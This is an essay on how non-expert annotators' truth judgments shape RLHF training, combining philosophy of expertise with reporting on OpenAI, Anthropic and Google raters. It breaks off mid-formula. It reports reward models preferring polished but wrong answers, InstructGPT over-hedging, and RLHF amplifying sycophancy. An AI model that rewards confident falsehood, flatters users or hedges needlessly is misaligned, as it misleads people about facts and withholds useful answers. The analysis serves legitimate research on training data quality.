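# Whose judgment decides what counts as true in human-curated AI training data

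## How human judgments of truth enter training, and the novice/expert problem

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of existing text. Developers then correct its behavior with material that people make for the purpose. Paid annotators (also called labelers, raters or trainers) write sample answers, choose the better of two answers, and grade answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Human-curated training data consists largely of these sample answers and the annotators' choices and grades, which are called labels.

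When annotators label statements for truth, they often do not know the subject. It is then unclear whether a label reflects the annotator's own judgment, that of whoever wrote a web page the annotator consulted, or that of the developer who wrote the instructions, and whether that judgment is reliable enough to train on. Philosophers have worked for much longer on the closely related problem of how a novice can decide which supposed expert to believe.

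In a hypothetical comparison task, an annotator without medical training sees two answers to a user's question about the usual adult starting dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. One answer says only 10 milligrams once a day. The other says 40 milligrams once a day, explains how the drug relaxes the blood vessels, and gives sensible advice about follow-up appointments. The annotator has to choose the more accurate answer without knowing that, in this example, 10 milligrams is correct.

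Real annotators have faced much the same task. In 2023 Google had contractors rate answers from Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini model. Google's training documents for these contractors included an example about Bard's dosage recommendations for lisinopril, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023) describes raters without specific expertise assessing answers on topics from medication doses to state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. The practice continued after Bard, and Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which draws on a Guardian report of September 2025, describes raters with no special expertise checking medical guidance, astrophysics and architecture.

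### From a label to the model's behavior

If the annotator had been asked to write an answer instead of choosing one, the developer would train the model to produce text like that answer, which is called a demonstration. An annotator who believed the 40-milligram figure and wrote it down would teach it to the model directly.

Comparisons take a longer route, which practitioners call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

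1. Annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, here accuracy.
2. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a separate model that takes any answer and returns a score for how well it meets the criterion.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine what it writes) so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

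In the simple form of this procedure, the reward model receives the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, but not the reasons for it. If the annotator picked the 40-milligram answer because it explained more, training pushes the reward model to score that answer above the correct one. The model will also tend to favor whatever features the longer answer shares with the winners of other comparisons, perhaps its length or apparent medical competence. The effect extends to questions no annotator saw, because reward models are used to score answers that nobody has rated.

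Training data may not preserve annotators' doubts. Coyne notes that developers can feed in either a yes or no, or a number such as the percentage of annotators who said yes. If they use only a yes or no, a three-to-two split is recorded the same way as unanimous agreement.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and reinforcement learning and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The resulting model still depends just as much on what the annotator chose.

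Developers also use labels to evaluate how good a model is. Google describes its raters' work this way. In a Guardian report that the sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces at length in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, the company says the ratings are one of many aggregated data points and do not directly affect its models. A grade used for evaluation does not change a model's parameters, but it can influence which version a company releases and which faults its engineers try to fix. A wrong grade on the lisinopril answer can therefore still do harm, though later and less visibly.

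### Three things a label might report

An annotator who marks the 10-milligram answer as more accurate might mean that 10 milligrams is the right starting dose, that they searched and found a page stating that figure, or only that they found the answer convincing.

An answer can be supported, correct or convincing without being all three. If a careless health website listed 40 milligrams as the starting dose, the longer answer would be supported but still wrong. A correct figure may have no support that a person can find in three minutes. People can also be convinced by details irrelevant to the dose, such as the explanation about blood vessels, which may be true but doesn't show that 40 is the right number.

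Support is a useful standard for people without medical training because they can often check it themselves. Finding "10 milligrams" on a page takes no knowledge of pharmacology. But a page about lisinopril may list several doses for several conditions, and matching the right one to the user's question takes some understanding.

Annotators and developers may disagree about what a rating is meant to measure. When Google's raters complained in 2023 about judging high-stakes subjects, the company replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating for tone, presentation and other attributes, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Kalkine. If so, a rater could have worried about whether a drug dose was correct while the company recorded the rating as a judgment of style.

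Coyne, who also uses medication dosage as an example, holds that the annotator's judgment on such a question should count as evidence about an objective fact. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the annotator is in a position to know the answer. The annotator in the example is not, so the label is useful evidence only if a person can choose the better of two answers without being able to check either.

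### The novice/expert problem

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether someone who understands what knowledge is, but doesn't know medicine, could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He reasons that testing a doctor means judging whether the doctor's statements and actions concerning health and disease are correct, which requires knowing medicine. He concludes that only a doctor can recognize another doctor, just as craftsmen can usually recognize others in their own trade. If Socrates is right, being a careful and intelligent reader will not help the annotator with lisinopril.

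Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, was more comfortable with the layperson's position. He noticed that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor. In his formula, layperson B has good reasons to believe that expert A has good reasons to believe a claim. B may never have done the relevant inquiry, may be unable to do it, and may not understand A's evidence even when A explains it. Hardwig still counted B's belief as rationally justified, because otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational.

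Hardwig therefore drew a strict rule that a layperson who acknowledges someone as an expert should defer to them. A patient with conflicting medical opinions should not read up a little and then make their own diagnosis. An annotator who spends two minutes on a search engine and then decides what dose sounds right does roughly what Hardwig warned against, unless they use the search to find someone to defer to.

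In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described the layperson's trust as "at least partially blind", and elsewhere in the paper simply as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that if reliance on experts is blind, it seems that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in it, and Hardwig has allowed a kind of skepticism that he meant to avoid.

Other philosophers dispute Hardwig's thesis that B has no evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues that B's good reasons for trusting A count as evidence too. In *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Miller and Freiman describe a similar reply, that laypeople usually have indirect evidence, such as several reports that agree, signs of an informant's competence and sincerity, or an expert's record of true predictions. They also describe Miller's argument in Hardwig's defense that someone relying on a scientist may be unable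 to tell whether the scientist's evidence is sound or defective.

Hardwig conceded that people cannot defer to experts if they have no way to find out who the experts are, and this is mostly the annotator's problem. When experts disagree and nobody can rank them, the layperson has to suspend belief or settle the matter on some admittedly nonrational basis. But a form that requires a choice between 10 and 40 milligrams does not let the annotator suspend belief.

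Goldman examines this kind of disagreement. He imagines a novice who hears two people, both claiming expertise, contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to settle the dispute, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can justifiably give more credence to one side than to the other without becoming an expert. The novice's problem resembles a comparison task, which also requires only choosing the better of two options. Goldman distinguishes it from the expert/expert problem, in which people who already know the field test each other's claims against their own knowledge.

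He also explains why a well-known view of testimony, held by Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, cannot help. They hold that people may accept what others tell them by default, without special evidence that the speaker is reliable. Even if they are right, the default applies equally to both speakers, and nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe that two incompatible doses are both correct.

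An expert, in Goldman's strong sense, has an extensive body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it successfully to new questions. Someone who knows only slightly more than a badly informed public, or who merely has a reputation for expertise, does not qualify. Critics have found gaps in this definition. Grundmann, in *Experts*, imagines Max, who knows no complex mathematics but can get answers at any time from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can give many true answers, but he is not a mathematician. An annotator with a good reference work is in Max's position. That may be enough for a question about a standard starting dose, but it will not be enough for one about an unusual patient whom the reference work does not cover.

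In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce distinguishes giving laypeople information they lack from contributing to the progress of a field, two functions that discussions of expertise tend to conflate. He reserves the word "expert" for people who can contribute to progress. Labeling data for accuracy mostly requires supplying correct information. To label claims about drug doses, for example, a developer needs people who reliably get doses right, even if they couldn't run a drug trial.

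### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have for preferring one supposed expert over another: the arguments the experts present, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including the appraisals behind formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He does not claim the list is complete. His novices are people like jurors and patients, who know whom they are listening to, whereas annotators often have to judge two unsigned texts while being timed.

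Annotators have only the text, so the obvious place to start is with its arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot check its truth from personal knowledge, and exoteric when the novice can. Difficult vocabulary is only part of what makes a statement esoteric. "An adult starts on 10 milligrams once a day" is in plain English, but it is esoteric to an annotator who doesn't know the correct dose.

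An argument gives a listener direct justification when the listener becomes justified in believing its premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. A novice will rarely get this from an argument with premises from pharmacology. Goldman's alternative is indirect argumentative justification, in which the listener judges how the two sides argue and infers which of them knows more. In his example, one expert has an apparent rebuttal for every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other offers none in return. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the first expert's greater expertise would explain the pattern and make that expert's conclusion more likely to be true.

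The two lisinopril answers contain no such pattern, because neither responds to the other. The annotator is left to compare their polish. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies as another possible sign of knowledge but distrusts them, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. In a footnote, he adds a warning from Scott Brewer, who wrote on scientific testimony in court, that demeanor is an especially untrustworthy guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanor. Training on ratings creates something close to such a market, because answers that impress raters score higher.

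To use agreement from other experts or appraisals by meta-experts, a novice must know who is speaking. A juror, for example, may learn that a witness holds a medical degree and that most cardiologists agree with her. An answer without an author has no credentials to check, and if a novice is comparing two answers from the same model, the model's reputation is no reason to prefer either one.

A web search restores some of this, since a hospital's or regulator's page comes from a named institution with a reputation. Searching is probably the annotator's best option, but it changes the label's meaning from "this dose is correct" to "a source that other people trust supports this dose." Finding the same figure on several pages adds less evidence than one might expect, because websites copy one another, and agreement counts only to the extent that the sources reached it at least partly independently.

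Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A reader who knew nothing about oncology could use that difference when deciding how far to trust an analysis.

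The annotator can also use it to choose between web pages, such as a seller's and a public health agency's. It gives little help in choosing between the answers themselves. If one model produced both answers, any bias from its training is likely to affect both, and Goldman observes that a bias shared by a whole group is hard for an outsider to detect.

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, because a novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers even if he couldn't judge them when they were given. A statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric later, when anyone can. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right before others can check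 must have some special way of knowing. The same reasoning applies to people who repair air conditioners and to doctors who pick, from tens of thousands of medicines, the one that relieves an illness.

Medicine thus looks like a good case for track records, but the annotator doesn't benefit from them. The annotator's work on the lisinopril question ends when they submit the form. If the dose ever becomes exoteric, it does so in a clinic, to people who will never tell the annotator what happened. Even a report from one patient would not settle much, because Goldman requires that the novice can see treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, and for blood pressure that means a comparison across many patients.

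Most of these checks also take time. One rater, quoted in the passage Casilli reproduces from the Guardian's report, had 30 minutes for each task when she started. After six months she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, and she came to doubt the quality of her work. A rater can look up a starting dose in 15 minutes, but that isn't enough time to find out whether a long answer about drug interactions leaves out an important one.

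### The developer's version of the problem

Coyne lists the decisions a developer has to make about annotators: how many to recruit and with what qualifications, how to word their instructions, how to check their results, and how to combine judgments that differ. He says a model's designers are no better placed than their annotators to judge medication dosages. The designers are novices about lisinopril as well, and they have to decide whose word on it to take.

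Developers commonly check annotators by scoring how often their answers match gold labels, which the developer prepares and treats as correct. Goldman describes a similar procedure among scientists, which Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. A scientist measures a colleague's authority by comparing the colleague's opinions on a subject with the scientist's own. This works for people who know the subject. But a developer that writes the wrong gold label for the lisinopril question will mark down the annotators who chose 10 milligrams and may drop them from the pool.

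High inter-annotator agreement, meaning that annotators usually give the same label, does not show that the labels are correct. If five people without medical training all prefer the longer of two answers to a medical question, they agree perfectly even if that answer is wrong.

A developer who hires a physician to write the gold labels must first choose the physician. Hardwig anticipated this extension of his formula, in which B trusts A on the word of a third person, C, who is better placed to judge A's reasons. He noted that B still relies on experts after asking C about A, and now relies on one more. The chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

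Still, a developer is much better placed to judge expertise than an annotator working against a timer. It can check the degrees and licenses of the people it hires. It can also give the same physician several hundred questions and compare the answers with later trial results or with other physicians' independent conclusions. Goldman thinks that once novices have verified some experts by their track records, they have reason to trust the people those experts train or vouch for. He also cautions against relying too much on credentials, citing Robyn Dawes's argument that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but much less expertise than they implied.

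Credentials also have to be in the right subject. GlobalLogic, the contractor that supplies many of Google's raters, divides them into generalist raters and "super raters", some of whom work in small groups with highly specialized knowledge, according to the Guardian's report in Casilli. Most of the early recruits were teachers, and others were writers, people with master's degrees in fine arts, and people with physics doctorates. A physicist is an expert on some prompts but a novice on the lisinopril question, and would choose between the same two answers as the annotator in the example, despite having more schooling.

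## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told their annotators

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on training an assistant with RLHF that included excerpts from their instructions to annotators. There is less evidence about Google's Gemini, and most of it comes from journalists who saw internal guidance in December 2024. The companies chose their annotators differently and gave accuracy different priority. For a question like the lisinopril one, the most important factor is what each company let annotators do when they didn't know the answer.

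### Who got the job

OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates flagged text that might upset people and ranked model outputs by overall quality, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a target average score of 6 out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers treated the cutoffs as flexible and used their own judgment to make the final choice.

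None of this tested knowledge of a subject. A candidate could do well by thinking like an OpenAI researcher, but that wouldn't help them check a drug dose unless the researcher knew the correct one. Coyne sees testing annotators against a developer's own labels as a sign that the developer wants them to apply its judgment to new cases rather than supply independent evidence.

Anthropic paid much less attention to whether annotators agreed with its researchers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited experienced US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to chat with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers judged workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations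 were, conjecturing that people who write well and raise interesting subjects are also better judges of answers. They did not filter workers by whether their choices matched the researchers' own. When they checked afterwards, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and 63% is about a quarter of the way. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 73% is agreement among annotators and the 63% is agreement between annotators and researchers. It also isn't clear that screening explains the gap, because OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and its members agreed slightly more often, about 77%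 of the time.

Low agreement isn't always the annotator's fault. When Bai and colleagues had annotators review each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two replies gets harder as a conversation becomes more sophisticated. Dropping everyone with a low score would have removed some of the annotators who asked the hardest questions.

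Anthropic's annotators had an advantage over OpenAI's because they wrote the questions. A nurse on Mechanical Turk could ask about drugs and judge the replies from her own knowledge. OpenAI's annotators mostly rated replies to prompts that customers had submitted, and had to guess what the customer wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the preferences they had trained into the model belonged to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to humanity in general. The annotators made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree and none had a doctorate. Customers also had influence because they supplied the prompts, and the first people on OpenAI's customer waitlist were its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues did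 not claim any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

It makes sense to collect annotators' preferences on how formal an email should be. Much of the work was like that, and only about 15% of the prompts asked the model to answer a question. But the same reward model also scored answers to factual questions, where preferences are useful only to the extent that annotators prefer correct answers.

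### Where accuracy ranked

For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators that a truthful output "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user." In its examples, a summary should not add details missing from the original text, and a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise instead of replying that the matter is unclear. An annotator can check the summary against the original text and the Clinton answer against general knowledge, but neither example helps an annotator decide which of two plausible drug doses is correct.

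In that evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. Annotators could favor a less truthful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Under these rules, annotators should choose the correct lisinopril answer no matter how little it explains, provided they can tell which answer is correct.

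OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data. When the same team of contractors evaluated the model, OpenAI had them prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about," as Ouyang and colleagues wrote. Doing the same in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request, and the researchers left those for later.

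A wrong dose doesn't help anybody, so even an annotator who puts helpfulness first should reject the 40-milligram answer if they know it is wrong. But an annotator who doesn't know will probably find the longer answer more helpful, and the instructions give them a reason to choose it.

InstructGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the output should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. So a developer can make a model more accurate without hiring experts to check every label. But the first result concerns errors that any careful reader can catch, and neither test provides much evidence about accuracy on specialized subjects.

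OpenAI also told annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When it was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

Anthropic's researchers wanted to test a training method, not define good behavior, so they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit." They were firmer about honesty, telling annotators that lying isn't helpful. In a longer set of instructions, they asked annotators to fact-check specific claims and to be very careful not to reward falsehoods. In one example, about introducing a new dog to a cat, they marked down an answer containing a made-up statistic about pet owners and warned that the model, which had no internet access, often invented web links.

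Yet Bai and colleagues also write that they "did not expect crowdworkers to fact-check our models significantly." Their annotators often preferred replies containing links that did not work. Clicking a link takes seconds and no expertise, so if annotators often failed to do that, it seems unlikely that many spent ten minutes checking a medical claim. The researchers thought human feedback worked best for intuitions that are hard to write as rules, and hoped other techniques would do more for honesty.

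Their reward model, which they call a preference model, made a mistake that looks a lot like the annotator's in the lisinopril example. A question in a separate test set asked how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted not knowing and suggested a Google search. The other gave a polished explanation, but said there were 270 electors in total (there are 538) and that a candidate needed 250 to win (the real number is 270). The reward model gave the polished reply a much higher score.

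This was the worst of three confident errors. In all three, the reward model preferred a misleading reply that sounded sophisticated to an honest but unhelpful one. Overall, 86% of its choices on the test were correct. Bai and colleagues point out that people had written the election replies, whereas the reward model had learned only from text written by models, so the example may have been unlike anything in its training.

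### When the annotator doesn't know

OpenAI's labeling screen had a "Skip" button beside "Submit." Ouyang and colleagues say in a footnote that they generally told annotators to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to do, although some annotators used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

Annotators who couldn't judge between two replies could also keep a guess out of the training data by choosing a tie or the weakest available preference. OpenAI discarded ties before training its reward model, and Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. Anthropic intended the middle buttons for replies that were equally good or bad, not for replies that annotators couldn't judge, but it discarded the comparison either way. It gave all the remaining choices equal weight, so a fairly hesitant choice counted as much as a certain one.

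Google's contractors once had a similar rule to skip any prompt they lacked the "critical expertise" to rate, such as one on coding or math. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that new guidance had reversed this. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays that report, quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better."

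Google replied that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, much as it later told the Guardian, and that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only what they understood.

The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google had released that week. It tests whether an answer is accurate "with respect to given inputs", meaning that the inputs support it, so a model that repeated a wrong dose from a document in the prompt would pass.

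Google's argument holds for style. A person with no medical training can judge whether an answer is readable, and their rating does no harm if they can leave the accuracy score blank. But Gemini's contractors also assess truthfulness, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, and the parts of an answer that a layperson understands are not a fair sample of the whole. The longer lisinopril answer is wrong, but it includes sensible advice about appointments and a clear account of how the drug works, while the correct answer is just a number. A conscientious annotator who rated only the parts they understood would find more to praise in the wrong answer.

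Removing the option to skip can also hide agreement among the annotators who know the answer, or let the others outvote them. Suppose ten annotators see the two lisinopril answers, and only two of them know the dose. If the other eight skip, the result is two votes to none for 10 milligrams. If all ten must choose, and six of the eight prefer the longer answer, the result is six to four for 40 milligrams, and majority rule makes the wrong answer the label. If the eight split evenly, 10 milligrams wins six to four, which looks like a controversy even though everyone who knew the dose agreed.

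The problem gets worse with fewer annotators per question. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. If one of the ten annotators is picked at random to label the lisinopril question, and six would choose the longer answer, the label has a 60% chance of being wrong. With a skip button, annotators who didn't know the answer could pass the question on until it reached one of the two who did.

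The notes that Google asked for could preserve some of this information. If the company sets aside accuracy ratings that carry a note, or sends those prompts to a specialist, adding a note has much the same effect as skipping the prompt. If it averages all the ratings, the note doesn't change the score. Google didn't say in its public reply which it does.

Skipping was only a partial solution because it depends on annotators recognizing the limits of their knowledge. Someone who confidently misremembers the dose as 40 milligrams will not skip. Annotators whose pay depends on the number of tasks they finish also have a reason to guess. A skip can also be ambiguous, since OpenAI's annotators were supposed to skip prompts when the task was very unclear too. Still, a developer can count skips by subject to learn roughly where its annotators lack knowledge, which it can't do if they have to rate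 every answer.

The Gemini raters the Guardian interviewed in September 2025 were still checking medical guidance without special expertise, which is consistent with the new rule having stayed in force. One had about ten minutes per task, according to the passage Casilli reproduces. That month Wired reported that more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI had lost their jobs. Wired also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically, according to a summary on Slashdot.

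### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator who can't judge an answer or skip it can ask another AI model. In June 2023, soon after chatbots became widely available, Fortune reported that many contractors who labeled data through Mechanical Turk were using AI to do the work. Anthropic had also collected most of its comparisons through Mechanical Turk, but before ChatGPT existed.

In September 2026, Joseph Cox of 404 Media revealed that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that it also uses human review. A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI in their work. International Business Times covered the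 firings the next day in *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal documents. One document bans people who review other contractors' work from using AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, to review or write feedback. It also forbids AI-detection software on the grounds that it is unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and tasks finished suspiciously fast. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

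It is hard to tell how common this is on OpenAI's projects. One anonymous contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but that is one person's impression and excludes anyone who wasn't caught.

If an annotator pastes both lisinopril answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the label records the chatbot's judgment. That may well make the label more accurate, because a current chatbot is much more likely than a layperson to know a standard starting dose. But the developer believes it has bought a human check on its model. If ChatGPT wrote the 40-milligram answer and the annotator asks ChatGPT whether it is right, the check is least reliable on the questions the model gets wrong.

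Agreement between annotators also becomes misleading when they consult the same chatbot. Five people may return identical labels, but the developer has collected only one opinion and has no record of whose it is.

The reviewers probably miss much of this. Odd wording and punctuation can reveal that a contractor had AI write their comments, but a choice between two answers has no wording to examine. A contractor who lets a chatbot choose, waits a few minutes and writes the comment in their own words would therefore be very hard to catch.

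Some labels don't record any judgment of accuracy, human or machine. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. Random choices mostly add noise, while deliberately bad ones train the reward model to prefer worse answers. Other annotators can outvote either kind of label only on questions that more than one person labels.

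## What non-expert ratings reward

Annotators who work honestly and follow their instructions may still reward something other than accuracy. Researchers test for this by comparing non-experts' ratings with a more careful judgment of the same answers. That judgment has come from the researchers themselves, from physicians, and from readers with no time limit, and it is sometimes open to dispute.

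### Errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone changes how many mistakes people find in it. They told chatbots to write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries in different styles. Some answers had to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, and others cautious, as if the model didn't know the topic. Others had to use simple words, as if for a child, or an expert's technical language. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions then marked the answers for several kinds of error.

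An instruction to sound cautious might also change how many mistakes a model really makes. The researchers therefore checked 300 of the answers carefully themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the two groups found factual errors at these rates:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
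| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones. The researchers found the fewest in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so left less room for mistakes, and about twice as many in the assertive ones. Crowdworkers reported errors about one-eleventh as often as the researchers did in assertive answers, about a fifth as often in answers written without a style instruction, and more than half as often in cautious answers. Complex language barely changed the number of factual errors crowdworkers reported.

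If the researchers divided their 300 answers evenly, they checked about 60 in each row, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The gap between the columns is much larger, though part of it may come from how the researchers combined the labels. They collected about four judgments per answer and took the most common one, so if only one person noticed an error, the answer counted as correct.

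Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical worker spent under three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error, so probably few of them looked up every fact.

Even the errors that people noticed didn't lower an answer's rating much. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues had a separate group score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and estimated how far each kind of reported error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When they varied the answers' style, assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. Good answers may sound more assured, so this doesn't prove that people were rewarding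 the tone.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were correct. An annotator who prefers the longer lisinopril answer makes the same mistake. People in the study became less confident when an explanation included words such as "I am not sure."

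Tone is a poor guide to whether a model's answer is right, because models mostly don't sound unsure when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to be much help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

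People respond to well-placed hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the conversational turns where an AI system was wrong, and acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. This required knowing the right answers. When they placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct turns, and the changes in acceptance were not statistically significant.

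### Lay readers and medical answers

The experiment closest to the lisinopril task is in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The study used 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public, including one about whether medical marijuana interacts with lisinopril. GPT-3, already an old model by then, answered them too, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. In one of the experiments, 96 laypeople each read ten questions with an answer from either GPT-3 or a doctor, without being told which.

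The laypeople judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. If those figures are typical, a lay annotator would reject only about one in eight of the AI answers that physicians doubted.

The physicians' grades also have problems. The physicians could answer "yes," "maybe" or "no" to whether an answer was accurate, and an answer with mostly "maybe" grades counted as low-accuracy, so some of the 87% may not have been badly wrong. The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. In a follow-up, Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew the source graded AI answers well below doctors' answers, while grades from a group who didn't know it showed no significant difference. Some answers may have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians distrusted AI.

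### Mostly right answers

The longer lisinopril answer is mostly right, but the dose is wrong. There is some evidence that annotators accept such answers even when they have everything they need to catch the error.

In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou studied four widely used collections of summaries. Each summary has one human label for whether it is faithful to its source document, meaning that the source supports what it says, whether or not that is true. Under the usual rule, every sentence must be supported, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence should fail, even though its average score would be 0.67.

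The collections had no human labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five AI models score each sentence. They then tested whether the human labels for whole summaries correlated better with a summary's average sentence score or with its lowest, which is the one the rule requires. The average correlated better for all five models on two of the collections and for three of the five on the other two.

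Mistakes by the AI judges could produce this pattern on their own. A single false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule but changes the average only slightly, so unreliable judges make the strict rule look like a poor match for human labels. To check for this, a person labeled 492 sentences by hand. The judges disagreed with that person on roughly 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the collection. The researchers calculated that this was too few to explain the result.

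The hand-checked examples are easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had passed but that contained at least one sentence flagged by all five AI judges. A reviewer checked a sample and confirmed that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five were unsupported. Such summaries made up from 2% of the passed summaries in one collection to 40% in another.

Comparing a summary with the document next to it doesn't require expertise. These annotators probably failed because checking every sentence is tedious, so hiring more knowledgeable people wouldn't necessarily help, but asking for a separate label on each sentence might.

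### From a 60% preference to a model's behavior

A modest bias in ratings can have a large effect on the finished model, because of how developers turn choices into rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. The standard formula turns a reward model's scores for two answers, written r_A and r_B, into the chance that people prefer the first:

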